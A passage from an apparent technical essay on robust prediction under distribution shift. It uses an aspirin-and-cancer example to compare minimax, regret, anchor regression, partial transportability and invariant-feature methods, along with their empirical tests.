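| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient is best only for shifts larger than about 3.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that real shifts are rarely unlimited, so a predictor designed for unlimited shifts loses accuracy unnecessarily. The same argument supports limiting α.

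Anchor regression doesn't need a causal graph, but it covers a narrower kind of change, in which something is added to the variables while the coefficients connecting them stay fixed. The method of Shen and colleagues includes anchor regression as a special case and also covers changes in the variance of what is added. Neither method covers a change in how strongly prescribing depends on cancer risk, which is the problem in the aspirin case.

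Londschien's method is for shifts that are large but rare. In one example, 90% of the data come from environments with shifts of size 1 in one direction, and 10% from environments with shifts of size 3 in another. Anchor regression averages over environments, so it needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shifts, which makes it also guard against much larger shifts in the common direction than those in the data. If the penalty uses only the worst tenth of environments, γ = 1 is enough. Londschien trained models to predict New York taxi fares from six million trips in July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as the environments. The models were then tested on trips in April 2020, during the pandemic. At a similar average error, Londschien's method had a lower error in the worst tenth of zones.

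### Who sets the limit, and on what evidence?

Records from a single source hospital contain no evidence about how far another hospital's policy may differ. With several hospitals, the modeller can look at the range of α. If all ten of ten hospitals have α of at least 0.7, and nothing distinguishes the target from them, the chance that its α is lower than all of theirs is 1 in 11. There is then roughly that chance that the guarantee of 0.323 doesn't apply. A doctor at the target hospital may know more, for example that it gives aspirin to everyone over sixty, which would be a reason to reject the limit altogether.

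Cross-validation is the usual way to choose a setting like γ, but it can only measure how much the sources differ from each other. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. They left out one of six similar databases at a time and chose the γ with the lowest average error on the left-out databases. This usually selected a γ between 1 and 4, which they considered reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for very different ones, such as a children's unit. Choosing γ by the worst database instead of the average was also a problem, because some databases were harder to predict for reasons unrelated to shift. For linear models, making ordinary regularisation ten times stronger reduced the best γ by a factor of about ten, so the best γ does not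 simply measure the expected size of a shift.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann suggest measuring the divergence between real datasets of the relevant kind, such as surveys from different countries, and using those values as a benchmark. They also recommend holding one conditional distribution fixed while another part shifts, because almost any finding can fail under a small shift in an arbitrary direction.

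Unlabelled target data reveal how much the inputs have shifted, which may also indicate how much the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examined 680 studies in which psychology laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. After they standardised both measures, the change in the outcome given participants' characteristics was often smaller than the change in those characteristics. Prediction intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much narrower than worst-case intervals. But the laboratories were all trying to follow the same protocol, and Jin and colleagues warn against applying the pattern where, for example, one study recruits students and another middle-aged people. A deliberate change of prescribing policy is closer to that exception. Aspirin use and pain could also remain about as common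 as before while their relation to cancer changed.

Whoever sets the limit should record it with the forecast, since someone at the target hospital may be able to see that the limit is wrong. If the target shifts in a direction that none of the sources show, the data may only partly determine even the worst-case loss.

### Would minimax regret be less pessimistic?

A common reply to the charge of pessimism is to judge a rule by its largest regret instead of its largest loss:

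regret(P, Q) = E(P, Q) − minimum over Q′ of E(P, Q′)

This means the adversary gains nothing by choosing a target just because it is hard for every predictor. Słowik and Bottou describe this as subtracting a separate constant for each distribution in a DRO problem, and note that finding the constants takes a lot of computation because each one requires solving a separate prediction problem.

In the running example, minimising the worst-case regret gives the same forecast as before. For a fixed q, the loss is linear in α and V(α) is concave, so the regret is convex and is largest at α = 0 or α = 1. At both ends, D can be inferred exactly from A, so V is zero and the regret equals the loss. The worst-case regret is therefore smallest when q² = 2(1 − q)², which again gives q = 0.586. Hospitals where no forecaster could do well therefore don't explain why this forecast is cautious.

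The two criteria part as soon as the modeller limits the policy. If α is between 0.7 and 1, the label is still fully predictable at α = 1, but at α = 0.7 even the best rule has a loss of 0.323. Subtracting this loss makes the lower end matter less:

| Criterion | q | Loss if α = 0.7 | Loss if α = 0.9 | Loss if α = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | 0.462 | 0.323 | 0.250 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
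| Minimax regret | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

The regret rule is nearly as good as the source predictor at the source hospital, where the lowest possible loss is 0.164. But its worst loss within the limit is 0.061 higher than that of the rule that minimises the worst risk, and its loss would be 1.137 under a complete reversal.

The criteria can also differ when the policy is unrestricted. At a prevalence of 20%, the policy with the greatest loss gives aspirin to nobody, and every patient's label is then hard to predict. For a patient with pain who doesn't take aspirin, the minimax forecast of cancer is 33% and the regret forecast is about 30%.

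Regret suits a forecaster who will be compared with what others could have achieved at the same hospital. Expected loss is the better measure if what matters is how many patients receive a wrong diagnosis, because an unavoidable error is as bad for the patient as an avoidable one. Using regret also does not remove the oddities of worst-case reasoning, as Lim and Park's example of the two treatments showed.

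## Can the method handle larger causal graphs, hidden causes and learned models?

So far the adversary has controlled one mechanism, the prescribing policy. In a larger system, several mechanisms may change at once, hidden causes may connect them, and there may be too many variables to solve the game by hand. Even in the running example, it can matter more which mechanisms change than how many.

### Freeing more mechanisms

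In this table, any mechanism that cannot change keeps its source value, with α = 0.9 for the policy.

| Mechanisms that may change | Best rule | Guaranteed Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Source predictor, q = 0.182 | 0.164 |
| P(D) | Source predictor, q = 0.182 | 0.164 |
| P(Z \| A, D) | Predict from aspirin alone | 0.180 |
| P(A \| D) | Robust rule, q = 0.586 | 0.343 |
| P(A \| D) and P(D) | Robust rule, q = 0.586 | 0.343 |
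| P(A \| D) and P(Z \| A, D) | One half for everyone | 0.500 |
| All three | One half for everyone | 0.500 |

Allowing P(D) to change does not raise the guaranteed loss here, even when the policy can also change, because the robust rule has the same expected loss in all four combinations of D and A. It does raise the guaranteed loss at a prevalence of 20%, as the group DRO example showed.

Letting P(Z | A, D) vary does little harm to the forecast while the policy is fixed, because aspirin use is then still good evidence about the disease. It does much more harm once the policy can also vary, because the adversary can then make both aspirin and pain independent of the disease, leaving the prevalence as the only safe forecast.

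The label's own mechanism can therefore change completely without making the label unpredictable, as long as some of the label's effects still depend on it in a known way. Predicting only from the label's direct causes is a common rule of thumb, but it can work poorly. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with a binary label and ten binary causes. The label records whether an odd number of the causes are present, except that a hidden factor flips it in 20% of cases. Another input, W, reveals the hidden factor almost perfectly in the two sources but not in the target. The last input, Z, copies the label 90% of the time and W otherwise. The frequencies of the ten causes also differ between settings.

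| Inputs used | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier that uses only the causes is stable, but it can never detect the hidden factor. Z is an effect of the label, and its mechanism is the same everywhere, so a classifier that uses Z does better in all three settings.

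### Several sources that share different parts

When there are several sources, each may share something different with the target. One hospital might have the same patients, and another the same laboratory equipment. Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the possible differences with a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra node for each source. Each extra node points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between its source and the target. Van Ommen's graph, with its single extra node pointing to aspirin, is the simplest case.

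A quantity is transportable if the diagram and the source data together determine its value in the target. The loss of a given predictor often isn't transportable, and more source data cannot make it so. The goal of partial transportability is instead to find the highest value that the loss could have. An upper bound on the loss is tight if any smaller bound would be too low for some target that fits both the diagram and the data.

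For variables with finitely many values, a canonical model lets us find this bound with a finite search instead of a search over every possible hidden cause. The model replaces all the hidden influences on a variable with one response type, which determines the variable's value for each combination of values of its direct causes. A binary variable with one binary cause has four types: always 0, always 1, the same as the cause, or the opposite. If two variables share a hidden cause, their types can be correlated.

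The modeller gives each source and the target a canonical model, then maximises the predictor's expected loss in the target under two constraints:

1. Each source model must reproduce that source's observed distribution.
2. Wherever the diagram gives two settings the same mechanism for a variable, the variable's response types must have the same distribution in both.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the maximum is the tight upper bound. In van Ommen's game, the second constraint fixes P(D) and P(Z | A, D) but leaves the policy free.

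### A hidden common cause

The paper's main illustration has only two binary variables, an input X and a label Y. X affects Y, and a hidden cause affects both. The target shares Y's mechanism with source 1 and X's mechanism with source 2. The classifier being evaluated always predicts the opposite of X. It is wrong in about 10% of cases in source 1 and about 5% in source 2 (the paper gives 0.11 and 0.06).

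X has two response types, 0 and 1, and Y has the four listed above, so each canonical model is a table of eight probabilities. The objective and constraints are linear, so the problem is a linear programme. The paper reports a worst-case error of 0.18 for the classifier.

However, the constraints as stated allow a much larger error. Suppose that the hidden cause divides the population into three groups:

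| Share of population | Y | X in source 1 | X in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.25% | Always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 18.25% | Always 1 | 0 | 1 in 77% of cases, otherwise 0 |
| 9.5% | Same as X | 0 or 1 equally often | 0 |

This reproduces the joint distribution of X and Y in source 1 exactly. It also makes X equal to 1 in 14% of target cases, as in source 2. Y's mechanism is different in source 2 and can be chosen to match the rest of that source's data. In the target, the classifier is wrong for everyone in the first and third groups and for 77% of the second, so its total error is 95.75%.

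In this version, X has almost no effect on Y. The hidden cause produces nearly all of their association in source 1, and a different mechanism for X reverses that association. The source data do not rule out this version. Either the paper's search stopped well short of the maximum or the search used a restriction not stated in the example. The three other deterministic classifiers (always predict 0, always predict 1, and predict the value of X) also have worst-case errors above 95%, so tossing a coin gives a better guarantee than any of them.

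How a hidden cause affects the method depends on its position in the causal graph. In the original aspirin case, van Ommen includes smoking as an unobserved variable, but smoking leaves P(D) and P(Z | A, D) invariant, so the guarantee of 0.343 holds.

Suppose instead that an unrecorded inflammation affects both who gets aspirin and how aspirin changes their pain. At the source, half of the sick patients who take aspirin have no pain. The records don't show how those patients would have felt without it, and all of them might have had pain. A new policy could take aspirin away from exactly these patients and, among the healthy, give it to exactly those who are free of pain without it. Every patient would then have pain, and half of the sick and half of the healthy could be taking aspirin. Neither pain nor aspirin use would give any information about the disease, so the guarantee would rise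 to 0.5. A hidden common cause of aspirin and pain can thus weaken the guarantee as much as freeing pain's own mechanism.

### Searching with neural networks

The number of response types grows extremely fast with the number of causes. A binary variable with two binary causes has 16, and one with five has about 4.3 billion. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the tables with neural causal models, in which a small neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. Variables with a hidden common cause receive some of the same noise. If two settings share a mechanism, their models use the same parameters for the corresponding network.

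Their algorithm, Neural-TR, reduces the work before it searches:

1. It drops every variable that has no influence on the label or the inputs of the predictor under test.
2. It divides the remaining variables into groups linked by hidden common causes.
3. If some source shares all of a group's mechanisms with the target, it learns that part of the distribution from that source and keeps it fixed.
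4. It models the other groups with neural networks and adjusts them by gradient ascent to make the predictor's loss in the target as large as possible. A penalty keeps the source models close to the source data.

One of the paper's examples has ten variables in three groups. A different source supplies each of the first two groups, so the search covers only the third. The fixed parts can come from any probabilistic model, including one already trained.

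A search like this finds the worst case for one predictor. To find a better predictor, Jalaldoust and colleagues repeat the search inside a loop called Causal Robust Optimization (CRO). In each round, Neural-TR finds a bad target for the current predictor, and CRO adds data from that target to a collection. CRO then uses group DRO to retrain the predictor, minimising its largest loss across the collected targets. The loop stops when the predictor's loss on the next target is hardly higher than its largest loss on those already collected.

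The running example needs only three rounds under Brier loss, if the loop begins with the source predictor:

| Round | Current forecast q | Worst policy found | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.182 | α = 0 | 1.339 |
| 2 | 1 | α = 1 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.586 | Every policy is equally bad | 0.343 |

After the first round, the collection contains only a complete reversal, so retraining gives q = 1. After the second, it contains both extremes, so retraining gives the robust rule, which is the best compromise between them. The loop must keep the earlier targets because training only on the latest one would make it switch between q = 1 and q = 0 forever.

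CRO uses the targets that the search has constructed as its groups, whereas ordinary group DRO uses the source hospitals. The constructed targets may be far from any source.

### Simulations and coloured digits

Jalaldoust and colleagues first used Neural-TR on the classifiers from the ten-cause example. The worst-case error was 90% for the classifier that used the causes and W, and stayed at about 20% for the one that used only the causes. Starting from a random classifier, CRO learned to predict from Z alone, with a reported worst-case error of 5%.

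The choice of Z is right, but the reported error is too low. If none of the ten causes is ever present, the label equals the hidden factor. If W is also always the opposite of that factor, W is wrong about the label every time. Z copies W in 10% of cases, so its error is 10%. The classifier that relies on the causes and W has an error of 100%. Both changes affect only mechanisms that the example leaves free to change. Gradient ascent can miss the worst target, which makes the reported bound too optimistic.

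A bound can also show that a set of predictors isn't worth using. In a simulation about smoking and lung cancer, three predictors had worst-case squared errors of about 0.4. Predicting a probability of one half for everyone would guarantee a squared error of 0.25.

The largest experiment used coloured MNIST, where the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit, shown in red or green, is five or higher. Colour matches the label, with red for "five or higher", in 90% of cases in one source and 80% in the other, but may have any relation to it in the target. The standard version flips a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only shape cannot have an error below 25%. One that uses only colour has errors of 10% and 20% in the sources, which is why ordinary training comes to rely on colour.

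| Training method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 0.95 |
| Group DRO over the two sources | 0.90 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.65 |
| Guessing at random | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 0.25 |
| CRO | about 0.25 |

Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same classifier is best in every source. Its worst-case error and that of group DRO are much higher here than in published benchmarks. The benchmarks use one fixed target, whereas Neural-TR constructs the worst target for each classifier.

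CRO progressed much as in the three rounds above. It constructed its first target for a random classifier, and that target happened to link green almost perfectly with high digits. The retrained classifier relied on that link, and the second target reversed it. A classifier trained on both targets had to ignore colour.

Jalaldoust and colleagues warn that the comparison with the other methods isn't direct, because only CRO received the selection diagram. The other methods couldn't use it. Someone who knows that the colouring may change can also convert the images to greyscale and get the same result without CRO.

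The experiment has the same structure as the aspirin problem, with colour in place of aspirin and the image in place of pain. But colour has no effect on the shape of a digit, so the experiment is like the version in which aspirin doesn't relieve pain and the best rule ignores the changeable variable. The experiment confirms that CRO can learn to ignore that variable when working from images, but it doesn't test the harder case, where the best rule has to make some use of it.

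### What the guarantee requires

For discrete variables, CRO stops after finitely many rounds. With enough source data, its worst-case loss is then within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible. This result depends on several conditions:

- The diagram must include every mechanism that may change and every hidden common cause. The proof offers no protection against an arrow that the modeller has left out.
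- The source samples must be large and the networks flexible enough to reproduce the source distributions. For the coloured digits, a generative network learned to draw an image from a label and a colour, so any systematic flaw in its drawings carries over to the bound.
- Each search must actually find the worst target. The two reported bounds that are too low show that this can fail even in small problems.

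The theorem also covers only classifiers that give one fixed answer for each input, although a randomised rule has a better guarantee under 0-1 loss in the running example.

A modeller can check a reported bound by trying extreme mechanisms by hand, as above. Any target that satisfies the constraints gives a lower limit on the true worst case, so a single target worse than the reported bound shows that the search stopped too early.

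Drawing the causal graph may be the hardest part of applying the method. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that needing a graph limits the method to a fairly narrow class of problems, and that text and images are hard to describe in causal terms. They suggest extending the method to partly known graphs.

### Linear models with unseen shifts

For numerical outcomes, a linear model can replace the search with a formula. Anchor regression, described earlier, protects against shifts in directions in which the source settings already differ. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what any method can achieve when the target also shifts in other directions. Their model for each setting is

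X = shift + η

Y = β · X + ξ

Here X is a list of inputs, and only the distribution of the shift differs between settings. The noise terms η and ξ may be correlated, because a hidden cause can affect both X and Y. The coefficients β are the causal effects of the inputs.

If the sources differ in the average of some input, the modeller can learn that input's causal effect from how Y moves with it. If the average is the same in every source, the modeller cannot separate the input's causal effect from the hidden cause's effect. Many values of β then fit the source data equally well, and each gives a different worst-case error in the target. Kostin and colleagues call this robust risk partly identified. They take the worst case over every shift up to a given size and every β that fits the data.

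The second worst case would be infinite without some limit on β, so the modeller has to assume one. For a predictor with coefficients b, the worst-case mean squared error is then

R₀(b) + γ · (βₛ − b)ᵀ M (βₛ − b) + γ′ · (K + |b′|)²

- R₀(b) is the error in an unshifted reference setting.
- The second term covers the directions in which the sources differ. βₛ is the part of β that the sources reveal, M describes the directions and relative sizes of the shifts, and γ sets their strength.
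- The third covers new directions. |b′| is the size of b in those directions, K is the largest size that the unknown part of β could have, and γ′ sets the strength of the shifts.

The third term penalises any use of inputs that shift in new ways. As an example that is not from the paper, suppose that a single input has a variance of 1 and never shifts in the sources. Regression gives it a coefficient of 1 and leaves an error variance of 1. The modeller assumes only that the true causal effect is between −2 and 2.

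| γ′ (mean squared shift) | Error of least squares | Error when ignoring the input | Best coefficient | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

For small shifts, the best predictor makes only limited use of the input, and from γ′ = 0.5 upwards it ignores the input. Kostin and colleagues prove that the same happens in general, and describe the best predictor as abstaining in the new directions once the shifts are large enough. Its error still grows with the shift, because the outcome moves by an unknown amount.

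The ranking of methods therefore depends on the directions in which the target shifts. If it shifts only in directions seen in the sources, γ′ is zero and anchor regression with the right γ is optimal. Anchor regression is also close to optimal for very small shifts in new directions. For larger shifts in new directions, the worst-case errors of both anchor regression and least squares generally grow faster than the best achievable error. When all the shifts are in new directions, the error of anchor regression grows no more slowly than that of least squares.

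### Estimating the linear predictor

The estimator minimises the three terms of the formula, with estimates in place of the unknown quantities. It estimates the directions of past shifts from how the means and covariances of the inputs differ between sources. It estimates βₛ by anchor regression with a very high γ, which forces the fit to agree across sources. The modeller chooses the limit on β and the two strengths. The estimator converges to the best predictor for those choices as the samples grow, if the estimates of the directions and of βₛ also converge.

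Kostin and colleagues tested it on measurements of gene activity in 162,751 single cells, some of which had had one gene suppressed in an earlier experiment. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined 10,691 untreated cells with only 20 in which one of those three genes had been suppressed. The test data contained cells with the same gene suppressed, cells with one of the other two suppressed, or a mixture of both.

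Anchor regression and the related method of Shen and colleagues had the lowest errors when all the test cells had the familiar kind of shift, but both did worse than least squares when a third or more of the cells had a new kind. The new estimator did best in those cases, and its lead grew with the share of new shifts. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the error of the invariance-based methods rose considerably.

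This is encouraging because the real system is unlikely to be exactly linear. But anchor regression used a fixed γ of 50, which is a strong setting. It is the same as least squares when γ = 1, so lowering γ to 1 would have removed at least its disadvantage against least squares. The new estimator also assumed that shifts could come from any direction, which suited the test.

The theory covers only shifts added to the inputs. It doesn't allow changes in the label's mechanism or in the hidden causes. Like anchor regression, it also doesn't cover a new prescribing policy.

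### Beyond linear models and multiple sources

Until recently, guarantees against shifts of limited size in this line of work applied only to linear models. In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) prove such a guarantee for a nonlinear method that first learns a representation of the inputs and then protects against shifts in that representation. They tested the method on simulated and single-cell data.

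A modeller with only one source cannot learn from differences between settings. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, instead use information within that source. They assume that the outcome is a function of its causes plus noise, and that the noise is independent of the function's value. The true function then has the same mean squared error whether its predictions are high or low. Their method penalises predictors whose error varies with the prediction. This is equivalent to reweighting the data by the prediction to create artificial settings and requiring the same error in all of them.

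Functions other than the causal one can pass the same check. For example, if all the variables are jointly normal, ordinary least squares passes it whether or not its coefficients are causal. Yang and colleagues therefore need a further condition to identify the causal function. When they combined their penalty with the method of Shen and colleagues on another single-cell dataset, the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

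The artificial settings change how often different inputs occur but keep the source's probability of the outcome given the inputs. On its own, the penalty therefore protects against a kind of covariate shift, but not against a new prescribing policy.

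## Does this caution pay on real data, and what if the assumptions are wrong?

If the prescribing policy hardly changes, a robust forecast will be less accurate than an ordinary one. Its guarantee may also fail if a mechanism that the modeller assumed was invariant has changed.

In the running example, if α stays at 0.9, the robust rule has a Brier loss of 0.343, compared with 0.164 for the source predictor. The source predictor's loss rises as α falls, and the two losses are equal at α = 0.763. The robust rule therefore does better only if α falls by more than about 0.14.

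The same threshold applies to averages, because the loss of a fixed rule is linear in α. Suppose a new hospital will either keep the policy of α = 0.9 or reverse it completely. The source predictor has the lower average loss unless the chance of a reversal is above about 15%. If the reversal happens, though, the source predictor's loss is 1.339.

Only real data can show how often shifts are large enough to justify the caution. Most available tests use invariant inputs or the surgery estimator. The exception is a study of sepsis records, which also trains the full minimax rule.

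### When a few target labels exist

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers a modeller with many source cases and a few labelled target cases. The modeller has a list of candidate sets of inputs that may be invariant, but isn't sure which are. The modeller fits a linear regression to the source data for each candidate set, then uses the target cases to choose among the regressions.

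The example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. Every noise term has variance 1. Both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t between source and target, while the other symptom keeps its mechanism.

| Inputs used | Mean squared error in the target |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Using all the variables is best until the shift reaches 1.22 standard deviations of the noise. Using only the causes, the most cautious choice, doesn't beat using all the variables until the shift reaches 2.45 standard deviations.

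The number of target labels the modeller needs depends on Δ, the gap in target error between the best candidate and the others. If source data are plentiful and the best candidate is good, a number of labels proportional to log(number of candidates)/Δ is enough, as long as it exceeds a minimum that grows with the number of inputs. With two candidates and fewer than about 1/Δ labels, no method can reliably avoid an extra error of order Δ. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target sample may take about 1/Δ² labels. For Δ = 0.01, that is 10,000 labels instead of 100, ignoring constants.

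The procedure that achieves the better rate first fits a regression to half of the target cases and discards every candidate too far from it. If no candidates remain, it returns the target-only regression, so its guarantee is never much worse than the guarantee for ignoring the source. Otherwise, it uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates into one predictor, discards those far from that predictor, and repeats.

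In simulations with only four or eight labelled target cases, the procedure chose the all-inputs predictor when the shift was small. When the shift was large, its error approached 1/2, even if the list contained all 16 subsets of the inputs and so used no causal knowledge. For medium shifts, four cases were too few to rule out the bad candidates, and longer lists did more harm. Causal knowledge therefore helped most with medium shifts, which were large enough to affect predictions but hard to detect from so few cases.

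The aspirin problem is similar. When α is close to 0.763, it would take many confirmed diagnoses to tell whether the source predictor or the robust rule is better, but choosing the wrong one does little harm.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on sensor readings from a physical device and on gene activity in single cells. For the gene data, they chose one gene at random as the outcome and used nine others as inputs. An invariance test rejected every set of inputs because many unrecorded variables affect these genes, so they had to use all 512 subsets as candidates. All of these experiments concern invariant predictors for one fixed target, not the minimax rule.

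### The minimax rule on sepsis records

Subbaswamy and colleagues (2022) used the records of 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that occurred in about 2% of visits. The mechanism that could change was the doctors' policy for ordering a lactate test, which they ordered in 11% of visits. As in the aspirin example, the label (whether the patient has sepsis) affects whether doctors order the test, and both affect the laboratory data that the predictor uses.

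They fitted a model of the ordering policy, then varied how strongly an order depended on sepsis over 100 values. For each value, they reweighted the test patients to imitate a hospital with that policy. They compared four logistic regressions, all trained with Brier loss:

- an ordinary model that used every input
- a model without the lactate inputs
- the surgery estimator
- the minimax rule, which they trained by alternating between small changes to the policy that raised the loss and small changes to the predictor that lowered it.

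The ordinary model did worse than the other three when sepsis patients were no longer much more likely than others to get the test. The minimax rule had the lowest worst-case loss, and its loss was nearly constant across policies, as the theory predicts. But its worst case was only slightly better than surgery's, and unlike surgery, it did not improve under policies that tested sepsis patients more often. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that surgery might be better on average for these data.

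Under log loss, the minimax rule was worse than surgery at every policy. The rule had been trained for Brier loss, and the worst-case policy depends on the loss function. Training was also sensitive to step size, so some of the minimax rule's weakness may come from the training algorithm.

The experiment created shifts by reweighting real patient data. Reweighting changes only the ordering policy, so the other mechanisms stayed the same by design. The experiment therefore shows how the minimax rule performs when its assumptions hold, and how small its advantage over a simpler method can be. It gives no evidence about whether the assumptions would hold at a second hospital. The coloured-digit experiment by Jalaldoust and colleagues also trained a minimax predictor, but the experimenters created that shift too.

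### Bike rentals in different seasons

The 2018 surgery paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues includes an experiment with natural shifts, using 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals and weather over two years. In each year, they trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth, which gave eight tests. They predicted the square root of the number of rentals. They drew a plausible causal graph in which the mechanisms for humidity, temperature and wind change with the season.

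| Method | Tests with the lowest error | Average error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 (tied) | 33.9 | 47.7 |
| Anchor regression | 5 (one tied) | 33.5 | 46.7 |
| Invariant inputs | 0 | 38.3 | 48.2 |
| Surgery | 3 | 34.7 | 54.8 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests and the highest in two. The paper describes it as competitive, and it beat least squares in three of the four tests where least squares had its larger errors of the year. But a stable predictor is meant to avoid large errors, and surgery had the largest of all, in the third season of the second year. Either the graph is wrong or the seasons differ too little for stability to help. Anchor regression, which guards against shifts of limited size, did best overall.

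Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) used the same data differently in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, an earlier version of the 2022 paper. They trained two random forests on one season and tested them on the other three. One used all the weather inputs, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, the subset that a statistical method had selected as invariant.

| | All inputs | Invariant inputs |
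|---|---|---|
| Median error in the training season | 37 | 41 |
| Average error in other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range of errors in other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The model with all inputs was better on average, but its errors varied three times as much as the stable model's. The comparison slightly favours the stable model because the selection used data from every season, including the test seasons.

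The same paper simulates the choice for a forecaster who is unsure how far the changeable relation will move. The relation had a strength of 5 in the source, and the forecaster's prior was a normal distribution centered on that value. The unstable predictor did better on average until the prior's standard deviation reached about 3.1, but its worst case was worse under every prior.

### Causal features in ordinary tables

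Nastl and Hardt's *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024) is the broadest test of stable predictors. It covers 16 prediction tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, Nastl and Hardt chose the features that plausibly cause the outcome and compared models that used only those features with models that used all the features.

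Models that used all the features were more accurate than models that used only the causal features in every task, both in the training domain and in new ones. The causal models' accuracy also dropped no less between domains. Specialised causal learning methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. The findings held when the researchers allowed for mistakes in classifying the features.

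*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the relation between several of the causal features and the outcome changed across domains, while some of the other features were stable. On this reading, the experiment doesn't test whether invariant predictors generalise better, because many of the predictors were not invariant. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help a practitioner much, because Nastl and Hardt chose features from knowledge of the subject, as a careful modeller would, and this did not reliably find the stable ones.

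Neither paper tests the minimax rule, which can also use inputs that are effects of the outcome. But the warning that experts can easily be wrong about which relations are stable still applies to it.

### When the arrow points the other way

The assumptions can be wrong because an arrow in the causal graph points in the wrong direction. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, ask whether a diagnostic model should use a patient characteristic, such as age or body mass index, as an input. In their setting, the disease and the characteristic both affect a measurement such as an electrocardiogram (ECG).

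If the characteristic is a cause of the disease, the model should include it. A change in the mix of patients then doesn't affect the probability of disease given both the measurement and the characteristic, but it can change the probability given the measurement alone. In one simulation, disease raised the measurement in one group of patients and lowered it in the other. The second group made up 40% of the source. When it made up more than 80% of the target, a model that ignored group membership did worse than random guessing. With other numbers, leaving the characteristic out made almost no difference.

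If the characteristic is instead related to the disease only through a hidden cause, and that relation changes, a model that includes the characteristic can be less robust than one that omits it. The set of possible targets is then the same as Γ in the aspirin problem, with the characteristic replacing aspirin and the measurement replacing pain.

Source data from one hospital fit both graphs equally well. Suppose that, in the running example, A were a cause of D and only the frequency of A could change. P(D | A, Z) would then be invariant, and the source predictor would be the best rule at every hospital:

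| Rule | Worst loss if D affects A and the policy changes | Worst loss if A affects D and its frequency changes |
|---|---|---|
| Source predictor | 1.339 | 0.164 |
| Robust rule | 0.343 | 0.343 |

The robust guarantee still holds here if the causal arrow is reversed, because the rule has the same expected loss for every combination of A and D. The modeller accepts some extra expected loss for protection that isn't needed, but wrongly trusting the source predictor can add far more.

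With more variables, a modeller may be unable to draw the whole graph with confidence. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest learning a set of possible graphs from the data, since several graphs usually imply the same pattern of independence. The modeller can fit a stable predictor for each graph, but then needs data from a new setting to choose among the predictors. Looking for one predictor that is stable under all the graphs is safer, but such a predictor may not exist.

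### A small error in an invariant part

Even with the right graph, the numbers in an invariant part can be wrong. The robust rule relies on the claim that patients whose A differs from D always have pain. Suppose that 5% of them do not. The rule treats the absence of pain as proof that D equals A, so each of these patients has a Brier loss of 2, the highest possible. The expected loss for patients whose A differs from D becomes

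0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.343 = 0.426

Under a complete reversal of the policy, this is the loss for the whole population, so the worst case rises from 0.343 to 0.426. Part of the increase is unavoidable because pain is now weaker evidence, and even a modeller who knew the correct figure of 5% could only guarantee a loss of at most 0.376. The other 0.050 comes from being certain of a wrong figure. If the true figure were 9.5%, the robust rule's guarantee would be no better than that of forecasting one half for everyone.

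Under log loss, the guarantee fails because the rule gives zero probability to something that happens, which makes its expected loss infinite. Brier loss never exceeds 2, so if the modeller's probability of pain is wrong by δ for some combination of A and D, the expected loss for those patients is wrong by at most 2δ.

An error of this size can easily go unnoticed in the source data. At a hospital with α = 0.9, about 50 of every 1,000 patients are healthy and take aspirin. If 5% of such people have no pain, there is a 7.7% chance that all 50 in the sample have pain. A modeller who sees pain in all 50 can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate of painless patients is below 5.8%.

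### Widening the set

If the value of P(Z | A, D) is in doubt, the modeller can replace it with a range, such as a confidence interval, and let the adversary choose any value within it. The set of possible targets then includes every distribution consistent with that range. Because the range puts only linear limits on the joint probabilities, the set remains convex and the earlier methods still apply.

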